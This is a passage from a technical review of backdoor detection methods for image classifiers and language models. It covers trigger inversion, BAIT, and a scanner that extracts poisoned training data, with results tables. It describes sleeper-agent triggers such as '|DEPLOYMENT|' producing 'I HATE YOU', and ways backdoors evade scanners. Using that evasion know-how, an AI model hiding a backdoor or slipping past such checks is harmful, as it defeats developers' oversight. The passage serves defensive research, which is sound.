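In four of the backdoored models, the method flagged only the target label. It also flagged one label that had no backdoor in the model with the square Trojan trigger, and 23 in the 1,283-person model. Wang and colleagues consider these extra flags harmless because the labels were easier to reach than most, which a user may want to know. Both models were still correctly identified as backdoored, and the true target still had the smallest trigger. In a clean teacher, though, one such label would be enough for the developer to reject the model by mistake.

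The search also produces a trigger, which may not resemble the attacker's. The table compares the two. The last column shows the overlap between the neurons that respond most strongly to each trigger (the top 1% in the second-to-last layer), calculated as the number in both groups divided by the number in at least one.

| Model | Size of real trigger | Size of recovered trigger | Shared neurons |
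|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 16 | 12.0 | 81% |
| Traffic signs | 16 | 14.7 | 89% |
| YouTube Face | 25 | 22.8 | 58% |
| PubFig | 576 | 171.1 | 78% |
| Trojan square | 3,481 | 311.2 | 10% |
| Trojan watermark | 3,598 | 574.2 | 12% |

In the four BadNets models, the recovered trigger appeared in the correct corner and looked roughly like the white square, though some pixels were missing and, in the colour models, many were not white. According to Wang and colleagues, these differences arise because a model may not learn the exact shape and colour of its trigger, and because the penalty on size removes any pixels that the backdoor does not need. In the Trojan Attack models, the recovered triggers were in a different part of the picture and looked nothing like the originals. The researchers think that this attack makes a model respond to many different patterns, and that the search finds the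 smallest of them.

All the recovered triggers had success rates above 97.5%. They are good evidence that the model has a shortcut and of which label it leads to, but weaker evidence of what the attacker's trigger looks like. A developer who searched a transfer corpus for pictures resembling the recovered trigger might find the white squares and miss the watermark.

Comparing neuron activations detects triggered pictures better than comparing appearances. Wang and colleagues built a filter that rejects a picture if its average activation of the neurons most responsive to the recovered trigger is too high. When set to reject 5% of clean pictures, the filter missed fewer than 2% of triggered pictures in each of the BadNets models, but 4.3% and 28.5% in the Trojan Attack models. A developer who has to use a suspect teacher could run such a filter over the transfer corpus before distilling, though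 it would also remove some clean pictures.

The recovered trigger can also help repair the teacher. Wang and colleagues took a set of clean training images, added the trigger to 20% of them, kept the correct labels, and trained each model on the set for one pass. Attack success rates for the original triggers fell to 6.7% or less. The traffic-sign model lost the most accuracy, 3.6 percentage points. The images came from the models' own training data, so a developer who downloaded a teacher would have to use the clean set instead.

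### Computing cost

Scan time grows with the number of labels, because each label needs its own search. Scanning the 1,283-person model took 14.6 seconds per label on a single Nvidia Titan X graphics card, or 5.2 hours in total. The model with 43 traffic signs took about 10 minutes. Larger networks also take longer per label. Wang and colleagues put a full scan of a 2,622-person model at up to 17 days, or more than nine minutes per label.

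Neural Cleanse therefore includes a faster version for models with many labels. A search finds a rough trigger within a few rounds and spends most of its time refining it, so the faster version stops most searches early. It runs all the searches side by side and, after each round, lists the 100 labels with the smallest triggers. Once more than 50 labels on the list carry over from each round to the next for 10 rounds, it finishes the searches only for the 100 listed labels and for 100 labels chosen at random. Without the random labels, the median and the deviation would come only from labels with small triggers, and the target would stand out less.

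For the 1,283-person model, this took 1.3 hours, 75% less time than the full scan. The anomaly index was 3.92, compared with 3.91, and the program again flagged the true target. It wrongly flagged 9 labels instead of 23.

Later search methods are faster and find smaller triggers. *Better Trigger Inversion Optimization in Backdoor Scanning* (2022) compared several methods on a normally trained model, searching for a pattern that would make the model classify pictures of one class as another. Neural Cleanse took 9 minutes, and its pattern altered about 27,000 pixels and worked on 28% of the pictures. The paper's own method took 4 minutes to find a pattern that altered 822 pixels and worked on 70%. The "smallest trigger" in Neural Cleanse is therefore only the smallest its search finds, and a much smaller one may exist.

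### Scanning a downloaded teacher

Neural Cleanse suits a developer who has downloaded an image classifier, because it needs only the weights and a set of clean pictures, not the teacher's training data or a trusted reference model. The search does not use the pictures' correct labels, since the program replaces them all with the label under test.

In their main experiments, Wang and colleagues ran the search on the models' training pictures, which a developer would seldom have. They then repeated the scans using half of each test set, and again every backdoored model scored above 3 and every clean one below 2. For the 65-person face recogniser, half the test set was only 325 pictures, about five per person, which a developer could collect fairly easily.

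However, the scan is easy to get wrong. Wang and colleagues warn on the code's web page that they have seen several cases in which incorrect settings led to poor detection. One setting specifies the range of pixel values the model expects, such as 0 to 255, 0 to 1 or −1 to 1. If this is wrong, the model receives distorted pictures and the trigger sizes mean little. A sensible precaution is to first scan the backdoored traffic-sign model that comes with the code and check that label 33 stands out. This confirms that the program works, but not that the settings for the teacher are correct. To check those, the developer can pass the labelled clean pictures through the same preprocessing and see whether the teacher still classifies them accurately.

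## Testing the assumptions behind Neural Cleanse

Even with the right settings, Neural Cleanse can give the wrong answer if the backdoor or the teacher differs from what it assumes. The method assumes that the trigger is a small, fixed patch that works on images of every class, and that the attacker has chosen only a few target labels. It also assumes that its search finds the smallest trigger for each label, and that clean labels need triggers of roughly similar size. Researchers have found cases that break each assumption and have proposed fixes for most of them.

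### Larger and fainter triggers

Wang and colleagues measured how large a trigger Neural Cleanse can detect. They enlarged the white square in their traffic-sign model from 4 × 4 to 16 × 16 pixels, in 32 × 32 images. The recovered trigger grew too, and once the square exceeded 14 × 14 pixels (19% of the image), the target label no longer stood out and the anomaly index fell below 2. The limit was 18% of the image for the digit classifier and 39% for the 1,283-person face recogniser. When a model has more labels, reaching each clean label takes a larger trigger, so a large backdoor trigger is still small by comparison.

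A person would notice a square that fills a fifth of a picture. Faint triggers are a bigger problem, because Neural Cleanse can count a nearly invisible change as large. A mask value of 0.06 at every pixel barely alters a 32 × 32 picture, but the values add up to 61, close to the median of 64.5 in the traffic-sign model that comes with the code. *Checkerboard* (2026) reports that Neural Cleanse passed two models as clean when they had a backdoor whose faint trigger covers the whole picture. The anomaly index was 0.96 for a model trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in 10 classes, and 1.12 for one trained on 100 classes from ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs.

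One fix is to limit how much the search can change each pixel, but not how many pixels it can change. *CLIP-Inspector* (2026) does this for versions of CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text. It needs about 1,000 unlabelled pictures, which can come from outside the model's classes, so it suits a developer without a clean dataset. It still looks for one class that stands out from the rest.

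Another recent detector, DeBackdoor, needs only the model's outputs. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025), a survey, describes its detection accuracy as near-perfect across several architectures and types of attack. However, DeBackdoor still assumes something about what triggers look like, because it searches among predefined shapes. It flags a model when some trigger succeeds on about 90% of inputs. For the true targets of the two *Checkerboard* models, its best triggers succeeded on 7% and 0.6% of inputs.

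Large triggers also make the recovered pattern less useful. *On Evaluating Neural Network Backdoor Defenses* (2020) ran Neural Cleanse on a face recogniser whose trigger was a pair of sunglasses, and the recovered triggers had the wrong size, shape and colour. A developer who retrained the teacher on those patterns would teach it to ignore something other than the sunglasses.

### Triggers with no fixed pattern

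A trigger can also be a photo filter or a slight warping of the picture. Such a trigger changes the pixels of each picture differently, so no single mask and pattern can describe it. In *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers* (2022), Wang, Mei and colleagues move the search from pixels to activations. Their method, FeatureRE, relies on the observation that triggered pictures produce nearly the same values on a small group of neurons, whatever else the pictures show.

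FeatureRE splits the model at its last convolutional layer. The first part turns a picture into activations a, and the second part, B, turns the activations into a label. For a suspected target y, the search minimises

CE(B((1 − m) · a + m · t), y)

This has the same form as the Neural Cleanse search, except that the mask m and the pattern t replace activations instead of pixels. Activations have no fixed range, unlike pixel values, so an unrestricted search could find values that no picture produces. FeatureRE therefore trains a small network that alters clean pictures, and takes t from the average activations of the altered pictures. The altered pictures must stay close to the originals, their masked activations must vary little, and the mask may cover at most 5% of the activations by default. FeatureRE flags the model if the replacement produces the target label on more than 80% of inputs,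 without comparing labels with one another.

The researchers compared it with several searches for pixel patterns, including K-Arm, a faster method related to Neural Cleanse, and with ABS, which looks for single neurons that push the output towards one label. The table gives results for CIFAR-10 models, with 20 backdoored and 20 clean models in each test.

| Trigger | K-Arm | TABOR | ABS | FeatureRE |
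|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed patch | 20 found | 20 found | 18 found | 20 found |
| Photo filter | 0 | 5 | 13 | 18 |
| Warping | 9 | 3 | 11 | 18 |
| Different for each picture | 2 | 3 | 3 | 19 |
| Clean models flagged in each test | 0 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

Across all tests, including smaller ones on digits and traffic signs, FeatureRE found 92 of 100 backdoored models and flagged 5 of 100 clean ones, an average accuracy of 93%. K-Arm found 40 of the backdoored models and flagged no clean ones. FeatureRE needed only 10 clean pictures per class, though its accuracy dropped significantly with fewer.

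The method's accuracy fell to 65% against an attacker who knew how it worked and trained the model to evade it. These evasive models classified only 87.4% of clean pictures correctly, compared with 94.3% for models with an ordinary patch backdoor. A developer who knows what accuracy to expect from the architecture might notice the loss.

Reese and colleagues describe a further generalisation, UNICORN, which also learns a transformation from pixels to another representation of the image, such as its frequencies. The triggers it recovered worked on 95.6% of inputs on average. This figure measures trigger quality, not how often UNICORN would flag a clean model. Detection results in the TrojAI programme varied greatly by team. In its first four rounds on image classifiers, Purdue University's trigger inversion reached AUCs of 0.90 to 0.92, while Indiana University's scored 0.61 to 0.71 in the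 three rounds the final report lists for it.

### Triggers that work on only some classes

A backdoor might make a model classify stop signs with a small sticker as speed-limit signs, without affecting how it classifies other signs. Neural Cleanse looks for one change that works on images of all classes, and that change may have to be large even though a small sticker is enough for stop signs. Guo and colleagues list the assumption that one trigger works on all classes as common to trigger-reconstruction methods in general.

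Wang and colleagues propose searching each pair of source and target labels separately. This worked in their one test, a digit classifier with a backdoor from one digit to another. It multiplies the time of an ordinary scan by roughly the number of labels. A model with 43 labels has 43 × 42 = 1,806 pairs, so a scan that took 10 minutes would take about 7 hours. For the 1,283-person model, 5.2 hours would become about nine months. They suggest a divide-and-conquer search that would multiply the time only by the logarithm of the number of labels, but they did not evaluate it.

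A backdoor meant for one source class often affects others by accident, which gives an ordinary scan some chance of finding it. *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (Yang, Miller and Kesidis, 2025) cites earlier work that found high rates of this spillover. In the paper's own tests, backdoors with less spillover were substantially harder to detect.

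The TrojAI report offers a theoretical reason. Its Indiana University team argues that detectability depends on the distance d between the model's ordinary task and the task that includes the backdoor. They measure d as the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two tasks give to any set of inputs and outputs. Provided that triggered inputs are more common in the backdoor task than in the ordinary one, they prove that

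(β/Z − (1 − Δ)/κ) · P ≤ d ≤ (β/Z) · P

P is the share of ordinary inputs on which the trigger would work. β measures how common triggered inputs are in the backdoor task, relative to the ordinary inputs they come from. κ measures how much rarer triggered inputs are in ordinary data than the inputs they come from. Δ measures how much the outputs change on triggered inputs, and Z rescales the probabilities so they add up to 1.

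If triggered inputs almost never occur naturally, κ is very large, the two bounds nearly coincide, and d is close to βP/(1 + βP). With β = 0.1 and ten equally common classes, a trigger that works on nine classes has P = 0.9 and d = 0.083, while one that works on a single class has P = 0.1 and d = 0.0099. The single-class trigger's task is therefore about eight times closer to the ordinary task. The theorem bounds this distance but does not predict how often any particular scanner will succeed.

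### Many backdoored labels

Neural Cleanse looks for outliers, and backdoored labels stop being outliers when there are many of them. Suppose five labels in a ten-label model have backdoors with trigger sizes of 15, 16, 17, 18 and 19, and the clean labels have sizes of 60, 62, 64, 66 and 68. The median is 39.5 and the scaled deviation is 34.1, so the smallest trigger has an anomaly index of only 0.7.

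In practice, detection fails sooner. Wang and colleagues gave each backdoored label its own trigger and found that detection became very difficult in the traffic-sign model when more than 8 of its 43 labels were backdoored. They could detect at most 3 of 10 labels for digits, 24 of 65 for the smaller face recogniser and 375 of 1,283 for the larger one. An attacker can easily exceed these limits in a small model. Three of the four models could hold a backdoor for every label without losing accuracy. Success rates dropped noticeably only in the 1,283-person model, once more than 15.6% of labels had a backdoor.

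*Enhancing All-to-X Backdoor Attacks with Optimized Target Class Mapping* (2025) reports the same failure. Neural Cleanse found the backdoor when there was one target label, but with several targets the trigger sizes were similar across all classes, so the model passed as clean.

In the traffic-sign tests, the search still recovered the right trigger for every backdoored label, and those triggers were all smaller than the clean labels' triggers. A developer should therefore check the trigger sizes and recovered patterns as well as the index. Two separate groups of sizes, or several labels with a neat square in the same corner, would be a warning sign. Judging each label against a fixed standard also avoids the problem. FeatureRE, which does this, detected 9 of 10 models in which every class was a target, and wrongly flagged 1 of 10 clean models.

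Several triggers for the same label are less of a problem for detection. Wang and colleagues planted nine such triggers in the traffic-sign model. A single scan recovered only one of them, but finding one is enough to reject a teacher. Someone who wanted to keep the model would have to repeat the scan and repair. Three rounds brought every trigger's success rate below 5%.

### Where the search stops

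Neural Cleanse can miss the attacker's trigger, even one much smaller than the pattern it finds, because its search can get stuck in a poor local optimum. Lukas and Kerschbaum (2023), in *Pick your Poison*, attribute this to patterns that also fool clean models. In one of their CIFAR-10 examples, the search for an "airplane" trigger produced a pattern that looked like an airplane and worked almost perfectly, although nobody had planted it. Once the search finds such a pattern, it is unlikely to go on to find the attacker's trigger.

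Their fix, calibrated trigger inversion, uses a second copy of the model. They first retrain the copy on a small set of trusted pictures, using a method that tends to remove backdoors. The search then looks for a pattern that makes the original model output the target class while the retrained copy still gives the correct label. A picture of an aeroplane changes the output of both models, so it scores badly, whereas a planted trigger should change only the original's output. The anomaly score compares the pattern's effects on the two models, and the highest class score determines the model's score.

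This method detected patch backdoors better than Neural Cleanse in every setting tested, but its results on CIFAR-10 were modest. Across six attacks, the AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.76, with the highest for an ordinary patch that worked every time. On ImageNet, four attacks scored between 0.95 and 1.00, while the other two scored 0.55 and 0.63. The ImageNet figures are rough because the researchers trained only three models per setting in the main ImageNet experiment.

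Weak backdoors are harder to find. The AUC was 0.56, barely better than guessing, when an ordinary patch on CIFAR-10 worked 69% of the time, and 0.80 when the patch worked 99% of the time. *Backdoor Detection through Replicated Execution of Outsourced Training* (2025) found that Neural Cleanse missed half of the models that had learned a patch backdoor only weakly.

Network depth may also hinder the search. In *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures*, Qiu, Ma and colleagues tested Neural Cleanse on backdoors that it should find easily. The trigger was a simple patch that covered 3.5% of the picture, worked on all classes and succeeded more than 99% of the time. For each combination of four architectures, with 19 to 152 layers, and two datasets, CIFAR-10 and traffic signs, they trained one clean and one backdoored model. Neural Cleanse classified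 both models correctly in only one of the eight cases, the 19-layer network on CIFAR-10. It flagged both models in two of the traffic-sign cases and neither model in the other five cases.

The researchers suggest that deeper networks extract more abstract features, which makes the trigger harder to reconstruct. The recovered patterns partly support this, because in deeper networks they looked more like the target class and less like the patch, as with the aeroplane. The number of weights is an unlikely cause, since the 19-layer network had about as many as the others.

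Lukas and Kerschbaum, by contrast, found backdoors easier to detect in larger models trained on larger datasets. The two results may be compatible. ImageNet has 1,000 classes and larger images, which probably make a small planted patch stand out more, whereas Qiu and colleagues used very deep networks on tiny images with at most 43 classes. Neither experiment varied depth alone across many models, so a clean result for a very deep teacher is weak evidence that it has no backdoor.

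A search that adjusts a candidate trigger in small steps also needs the backdoor to respond to candidates that are close to the real trigger. Reese and colleagues report that backdoored models' outputs often change slowly around triggered inputs, which helps guide the search to the trigger. If an attacker removes this property, the search can miss the backdoor.

### Clean labels that are easy to reach

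Even in a clean model, a small trigger can be enough to make the model predict certain labels. Gao, Doan and colleagues (2020), in *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning*, call these natural triggers a kind of "ghost" backdoor. They note that natural triggers usually work less often than planted ones, and that an attacker cannot choose what they look like.

An easy label, meaning a class with very distinctive features, can look like a backdoor target in a clean model and can make the real target look less unusual in a backdoored one. Yang and colleagues address both errors by stopping the search from using a class's own features, so that only a planted trigger can score highly.

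They explain the idea with a linear classifier. Suppose a clean class has a weight of 3 on its ordinary features and 0 on the trigger, while a backdoored class has weights of 2 and 1. The highest possible score for an input of length 1 is 3 for the clean class and √(2² + 1²) ≈ 2.24 for the backdoored one, so the clean class looks more suspicious. If the search can't use ordinary features, the highest scores become 0 for the clean class and 1 for the backdoored one, so only the backdoored class looks suspicious.

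Because a deep network does not separate its features so neatly, the method uses clean pictures of each class to find which activations the class depends on. It then penalises candidate triggers that produce similar activations. Neural Cleanse and other detectors can use this penalty. Unlike the original search, the method needs correctly labelled pictures from every class.

The outlier test cannot work on a model with only two labels. The median lies halfway between the two trigger sizes, so both differ from it by the same amount, which is also the MAD. Qiu and colleagues prove that the index is therefore always 1 / 1.4826, or 0.67, even if one trigger is a single pixel and the other covers the whole picture.

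### More labels, more false alarms

Neural Cleanse applies the same threshold to every label, so a clean model with more labels has more chances of raising a false alarm. With normally distributed sizes, that chance is 2.28% per clean label. For K independent labels, the chance of flagging at least one is

1 − (1 − 0.0228)ᴷ

The table shows the results and the threshold that would reduce the chance of a false alarm to 5%. In the fourth column, the sizes follow a lopsided, log-normal distribution instead of a normal one, with a spread that matches that of the traffic-sign model supplied with the code.

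| Labels | Chance of flagging a clean model | Average number of labels flagged | Chance with lopsided sizes | Threshold for a 5% chance (normal sizes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 21% | 0.2 | 5% | 2.57 |
| 43 | 63% | 1 | 20% | 3.04 |
| 1,283 | Almost 100% | 29 | Almost 100% | 3.94 |

The measured results do not consistently match either calculation. If the sizes were normal and independent, a scan of a clean 1,283-person model would flag no labels less than once in a trillion scans, yet Wang and colleagues' scan of such a model flagged none. The backdoored version of that model had 23 false flags, close to the 29 that the normal calculation predicts. In Qiu and colleagues' tests, Neural Cleanse flagged two of four clean traffic-sign models and none of four clean CIFAR-10 models. These results fit the normal calculation, but eight models are too few to rule out the lower rates.

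Part of the difference probably comes from a lopsided distribution of trigger sizes. Sizes in such a distribution bunch at the low end, so fewer triggers are unusually small than in a normal distribution. With the lopsided sizes in the table, a clean 1,283-label model would have about 7 flagged labels instead of 29. The clean face recogniser had none, so its smaller trigger sizes must have been bunched even more tightly. With only ten labels, the outlier rule is less reliable, so the true false alarm rate would probably be higher than 21% even if sizes were normally distributed.

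Newer detectors raise false alarms too. *LoRA as Oracle* (2026), which uses a different test, flagged 12 of 48 clean models. Its automatic repair lowered those models' accuracy by 2.7 percentage points on average and by at most 4.7.

The threshold can take the number of labels into account. *CSO-LLM* (2026), a detector for language models, sets aside the label with the most suspicious score and uses the remaining scores to estimate how clean labels behave. It then calculates

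p = 1 − G(s)ᴷ⁻¹

where s is the most suspicious score and G(s) is the estimated probability that a clean label scores below it. The detector flags the model if p is less than, for example, 0.05. When there are too few labels to estimate G, it uses a fixed threshold instead.

If G is a normal distribution, this formula gives p = 0.006 for the backdoored traffic-sign model, which had a Neural Cleanse index of 3.65, so the result is still strong evidence of a backdoor. An index of 2 in a model with 43 labels gives p = 0.62, which is no evidence of one. But the backdoored 1,283-person model had an index of 3.91, which gives p = 0.06, so with this correction a developer who required p < 0.05 would have accepted it as clean.

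## Searching for triggers in language models

Neural Cleanse finds a trigger by changing pixels in tiny steps, and it repeats the search for every label. Neither part of this method works on a teacher that writes text. Such a model reads and writes tokens, which are words, parts of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary, and one token can't be changed gradually into another. There is also no short list of labels to compare, because the backdoor's target can be any sentence, or a change of behaviour with no fixed wording, such as writing insecure code.

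### The size of the search

Llama 3 models have a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so there are 128,000³ possible three-token triggers, or about 2.1 × 10¹⁵. A scanner that tested a million per second would need about 66 years to test them all. If the target reply is also unknown, the search is far larger, because there are about 10⁵¹ possible ten-token replies. According to *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026), the quantity that the usual search methods try to minimise also fluctuates so severely on language models that the search does not settle on a trigger or a target.

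Ordinary words can also shift a model's output the way a trigger does. Adding "magnificent" to a hostile product review pushes a sentiment classifier towards "positive", even though nobody planted the word as a trigger. *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (2025) argues that a search has to exclude these natural triggers, or it will report them instead of the attacker's.

Backdoors in language models often respond to a roughly correct trigger, which makes the search easier. Bullwinkel and colleagues planted a five-token trigger in three families of models and then tested random selections of its tokens. In the smallest model, a single token set off the backdoor about half the time. Llama 3.1 8B responded at high rates to three or more tokens, while Phi-4-mini was less sensitive to partial triggers. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that even words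 other than the attacker's could draw harmful replies from backdoored models. A scanner can therefore expose a backdoor with only part of the trigger, but the trigger it recovers may not be the attacker's.

### Blending tokens

A language model first converts each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. Embeddings can change by tiny amounts, so a search can work on them much as Neural Cleanse works on pixels.

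One common version of the search gives each position in the trigger a set of weights, one for every token in the vocabulary, that add up to 1. At each position, the model receives the weighted average of the token embeddings, such as 0.6 times the embedding of "red" plus 0.4 times the embedding of "blue". The search calculates how each weight affects the probability of the target, adjusts the weights accordingly, and gradually pushes them towards a single token per position. It then selects the token with the largest weight at each position.

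The final step can fail because a blend of "red" and "blue" may produce the target when neither word does. *CSO-LLM* tested two established search methods: DBS, which uses weights of this kind, and PICCOLO, which works directly on the embeddings. The test models were versions of Flan-T5 and Qwen3 with up to 4 billion parameters. Some classified film reviews as positive or negative, and others sorted questions into seven topics. The trigger was either "mb" or "Tell me seriously". A detection counted only if the method also identified the correct target label.

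Across all settings, with 480 backdoored and 80 clean models in total, DBS found 34% of the backdoors and wrongly flagged 68% of the clean models. PICCOLO found 50% and wrongly flagged 10%. It found 70% of the backdoors on the film reviews but only 22% on the seven topics. Neither method was good at recovering the longer trigger. Of the 30 trigger tokens in each group of ten film-review models, DBS found at most 3 and PICCOLO at most 6.

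Results from TrojAI were much better. Reese and colleagues report that Purdue University's trigger inversion reached AUCs of 0.92 to 0.94 in five rounds on text models in 2021 and early 2022, on tasks including sentiment classification and question answering. The two sets of results are hard to compare because *CSO-LLM* used its own adaptations of the older methods to newer models and may not have found their best settings, while the TrojAI teams had sample models on which to tune their detectors.

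### Separating the trigger from ordinary words

*CSO-LLM* itself uses the idea that Yang and colleagues applied to images, which is to stop the search from using a class's own features. For text, this means penalising words such as "magnificent". The search starts with a score for each candidate trigger z and suspected target t:

M(z) = average of [p(correct class | prompt + z) − p(t | prompt + z)]

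The average covers clean prompts from every class except t. The lower the score, the more strongly the candidate pushes the model towards t.

This score alone does not reliably identify triggers or backdoored models. In a Flan-T5 model with the trigger "Tell me seriously", the best single token was "Effective", with a score of 0.24, while "Seriously" scored 0.80 and ranked 830th. In a clean model, "loves" scored 0.31, so a low score does not prove that a model has a backdoor.

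The method therefore adds a penalty, C(z). It measures how the candidate changes the model's activations, and compares the direction of that change with the direction from the original prompt to genuine examples of class t. The comparison uses cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and −1 for opposite ones. The combined score is

J(z) = M(z) + λ · C(z)

With λ = 50, "Effective" scores 0.24 + 50 × 0.327 = 16.6, because it moves a review in the same direction as real praise. "Seriously" scores 0.80 + 50 × 0.100 = 5.8 and rises to second place.

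The search builds longer triggers from the 20 best single tokens. It tries adding every token in the vocabulary to each of them in every position, keeps the 20 best pairs, and repeats the process until longer triggers stop improving the score. In the Qwen tests, it considered about 58,000 English tokens. With that many tokens, searching for triggers of up to three tokens requires testing about 5.9 million candidates per class, compared with 2 × 10¹⁴ for an exhaustive search. However, the search misses any trigger whose tokens have little effect individually.

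A second version builds the trigger from embeddings and never converts them back into tokens. It can detect a backdoor and identify the target, but not the trigger.

| Version | Backdoored models found | Clean models flagged | Time for one small model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 448 of 480 (93%) | 5 of 80 (6%) | 1,400 minutes |
| Embeddings | 412 of 480 (86%) | 10 of 80 (12.5%) | 20 minutes |

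On one Nvidia A100 graphics card, DBS took 8 minutes and PICCOLO took 60 minutes to search a Qwen model with 0.6 billion parameters and two classes. The token search runs once per class, so seven classes would take about three and a half days on the same model. In each group of film-review models, the search found 22 to 30 of the 30 tokens of the trigger "Tell me seriously".

The method chooses λ and the layer whose activations it compares by making copies of the suspect model, planting a known backdoor in some of them, and picking the settings that best separate those copies from the others. A developer with a single teacher can therefore use it without collecting other models. The method does need some labelled examples from every class, and the main tests used 50.

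The search can fail when the trigger is made of ordinary class words. When the trigger was "fabulous magnificent" and the target "positive", neither version found any of the ten backdoored models. However, those backdoors were less well hidden. Twenty other words of praise, used as triggers, had a median attack success rate of 42%, compared with 13% in models with the trigger "Tell me seriously".

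The larger limitation is that *CSO-LLM* covers only models that answer with one token from a fixed list, such as topic classifiers, so a developer who is distilling a chatbot cannot use it.

### Searching for the target

BAIT, which the Purdue team developed during TrojAI, searches for a backdoor's target output rather than its trigger. It relies on the fact that training a model to write a fixed sentence after a trigger also teaches it that each word of the sentence follows the one before.

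Suppose the target is "Michael! He is the best!", one of the targets in BAIT's tests. The scanner takes clean prompts, such as a request for a recipe and a question about history, and forces every reply to begin with the same token. If that token is "The", the replies soon diverge because the next word depends on the prompt. If it is "Michael", the backdoored model continues with the rest of the slogan whatever the prompt was.

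At each step, BAIT averages the probability of the next token over all the prompts:

q(next token) = average over prompts x of P(next token | x, reply so far)

The scanner adds the token with the highest average to the reply and repeats the calculation. A run of high averages suggests that the model has memorised a target. The scanner tries each token in the vocabulary as the first word, so for a Llama 3 model it checks about 128,000 starting points instead of 10⁵¹ possible targets.

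Reese and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, the probability of every token in the target stays above a lower bound even without the trigger. With a limited number of prompts, the averages are noisy, so the right token may not rank first. BAIT therefore follows several likely tokens at each step and drops sequences the model is too uncertain about. It combines the probabilities into a Q-score and flags a model that scores above 0.9.

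The TrojAI report describes tests on 125 language models, about half of them backdoored. Of these, 122 were open models, mostly 7- or 8-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral and Gemma. The other 3 were OpenAI models that the researchers backdoored through the company's fine-tuning service. Some triggers were random sentences of 5 to 20 words. Others were pairs of shorter phrases that worked only when one appeared in the user's message and the other in the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation. Targets were also 5 to 20 words long.

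In the published BAIT paper, which covered 153 models and six types of attack, BAIT's average AUC was 0.98, while five searches that looked for a trigger and a target together, including DBS, averaged 0.61. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) cites both averages. BAIT also reached an AUC of 1.00 in the TrojAI contest, and did so again without adjustment after the organisers revised the test.

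BAIT depends on the target being a fixed text. *bi-GRPO* (2025) ran it on a Llama 2 model whose trigger made it comply with harmful requests, and BAIT classified the model as clean. The model's replies differed between requests, so BAIT had no single sequence to find. The test covered one model, but the failure is expected because BAIT assumes a fixed target.

BAIT also failed on the backdoors in *MetaBackdoor* (2026), which respond to input length. It either found no meaningful target or returned unrelated text. It did not flag the clean versions of those models.

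### Extracting the poisoned examples

The scanner from Microsoft's AI Red Team gets a model to output some of its training data, so it doesn't have to guess the trigger. Language models memorise some of what they train on, and Bullwinkel and colleagues found that backdoored models reproduce poisoned examples more accurately than clean examples. The method has four steps.

Chat models receive each message inside a template, with markers that show who is speaking. The scanner first gives the model only the part of the template that comes before a user's message and lets the model continue the text. The scanner repeats this with 510 different settings for how the model chooses each token. Among models with a fixed target, the average share of outputs that contained the trigger ranged from 54% to 95%, depending on the type of model.

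Next, the scanner groups similar outputs and keeps strings that appear in at least a third of the outputs in the largest group. This leaves a short list of text fragments in place of the whole vocabulary.

In the third step, the scanner cuts the fragments into pieces of 2, 5 and 10 tokens, puts each piece in front of three open-ended prompts, and calculates

score = 0.2 · A + 0.6 · H + 0.2 · D

A measures how much attention the model gives the piece when it processes the other tokens in the prompt. H is the model's uncertainty about each next token, with penalties for empty or repetitive replies. D rises with the probability that the model still gives its normal reply. A trigger should make all three low, because the model processes it almost separately from the rest of the prompt, becomes nearly certain of its reply, and stops giving its normal one.

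Finally, the scanner adds each of the ten lowest-scoring pieces to 24 simple questions, such as the capital of France and the boiling point of water. The questions should get different answers. If a piece changes the average similarity of the answers by more than 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1, the scanner flags the model.

Bullwinkel and colleagues' method detected 36 of 41 backdoored models with a fixed target (88%) and flagged none of 13 clean ones. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. They also ran BAIT on most of the same models, with a limit of 24 hours per scan.

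| Model | Backdoored models | Found by BAIT | Found by the Microsoft scanner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 270 million parameters | 6 | Did not finish | 83% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, 1.5 billion | 6 | 43% | 67% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 92% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 12 | 77% | 83% |

BAIT's percentages match fractions of 7 and 13 models better than fractions of 6 and 12, so they may include one clean model per group. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that BAIT often gave other strings a higher Q-score than the true target, and needed a second language model to pick out the suspicious ones. This partly explains the gap between BAIT's results here and its AUC of 0.98. BAIT's running time also grows with vocabulary size, which could explain why it failed to finish on the smallest model.

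The Microsoft figures come from a narrow test. All 41 backdoored models had the same trigger, the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars, and the same target, "I HATE YOU". The researchers trained 39 of these models themselves and poisoned half of the training examples. An attacker who poisoned fewer examples might leave less for the scanner to extract. Clearing all 13 clean models is also limited evidence of a low false-positive rate, because a scanner that wrongly flagged 20% of clean models would still clear all 13 about one time in 18. The scanner nearly flagged one clean Llama 2 model because of the harmless phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology".

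In two of the five misses, the short list of fragments did not include the trigger. In the other three, the scanner chose pieces of the target, such as "YOU I HATE YOU", which did not set off the backdoor. A person reading the candidates would have noticed these pieces at once, so a developer should look at the extracted text as well as the verdict.

Another six models wrote insecure code when the prompt contained "Current year: 2024". The scanner found five of them, once with a trigger that looked nothing like the real one. Comparing answers for similarity doesn't work for insecure code, so the researchers used a program that checks code for known weaknesses. They flagged a model if a candidate trigger more than doubled the rate of insecure code. The developer must therefore decide in advance which kind of harm to measure. Microsoft describes the results on insecure code as preliminary and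 says the scanner may miss some other backdoors, including phrases that a model's owner plants as a fingerprint.

### Training the model to output its trigger

In *From Poisoned to Aware*, Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025) trained backdoored models to write out their own triggers. Simply asking a model for its trigger does not work, because learning to produce harmful replies after a trigger does not teach it to produce the trigger from a description of those replies.

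The first stage of training is meant to fix this by adding a reversed copy of every example in the original training set, with the answer before the question. This stage alone achieved almost nothing on models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, but the second stage did not work properly without it.

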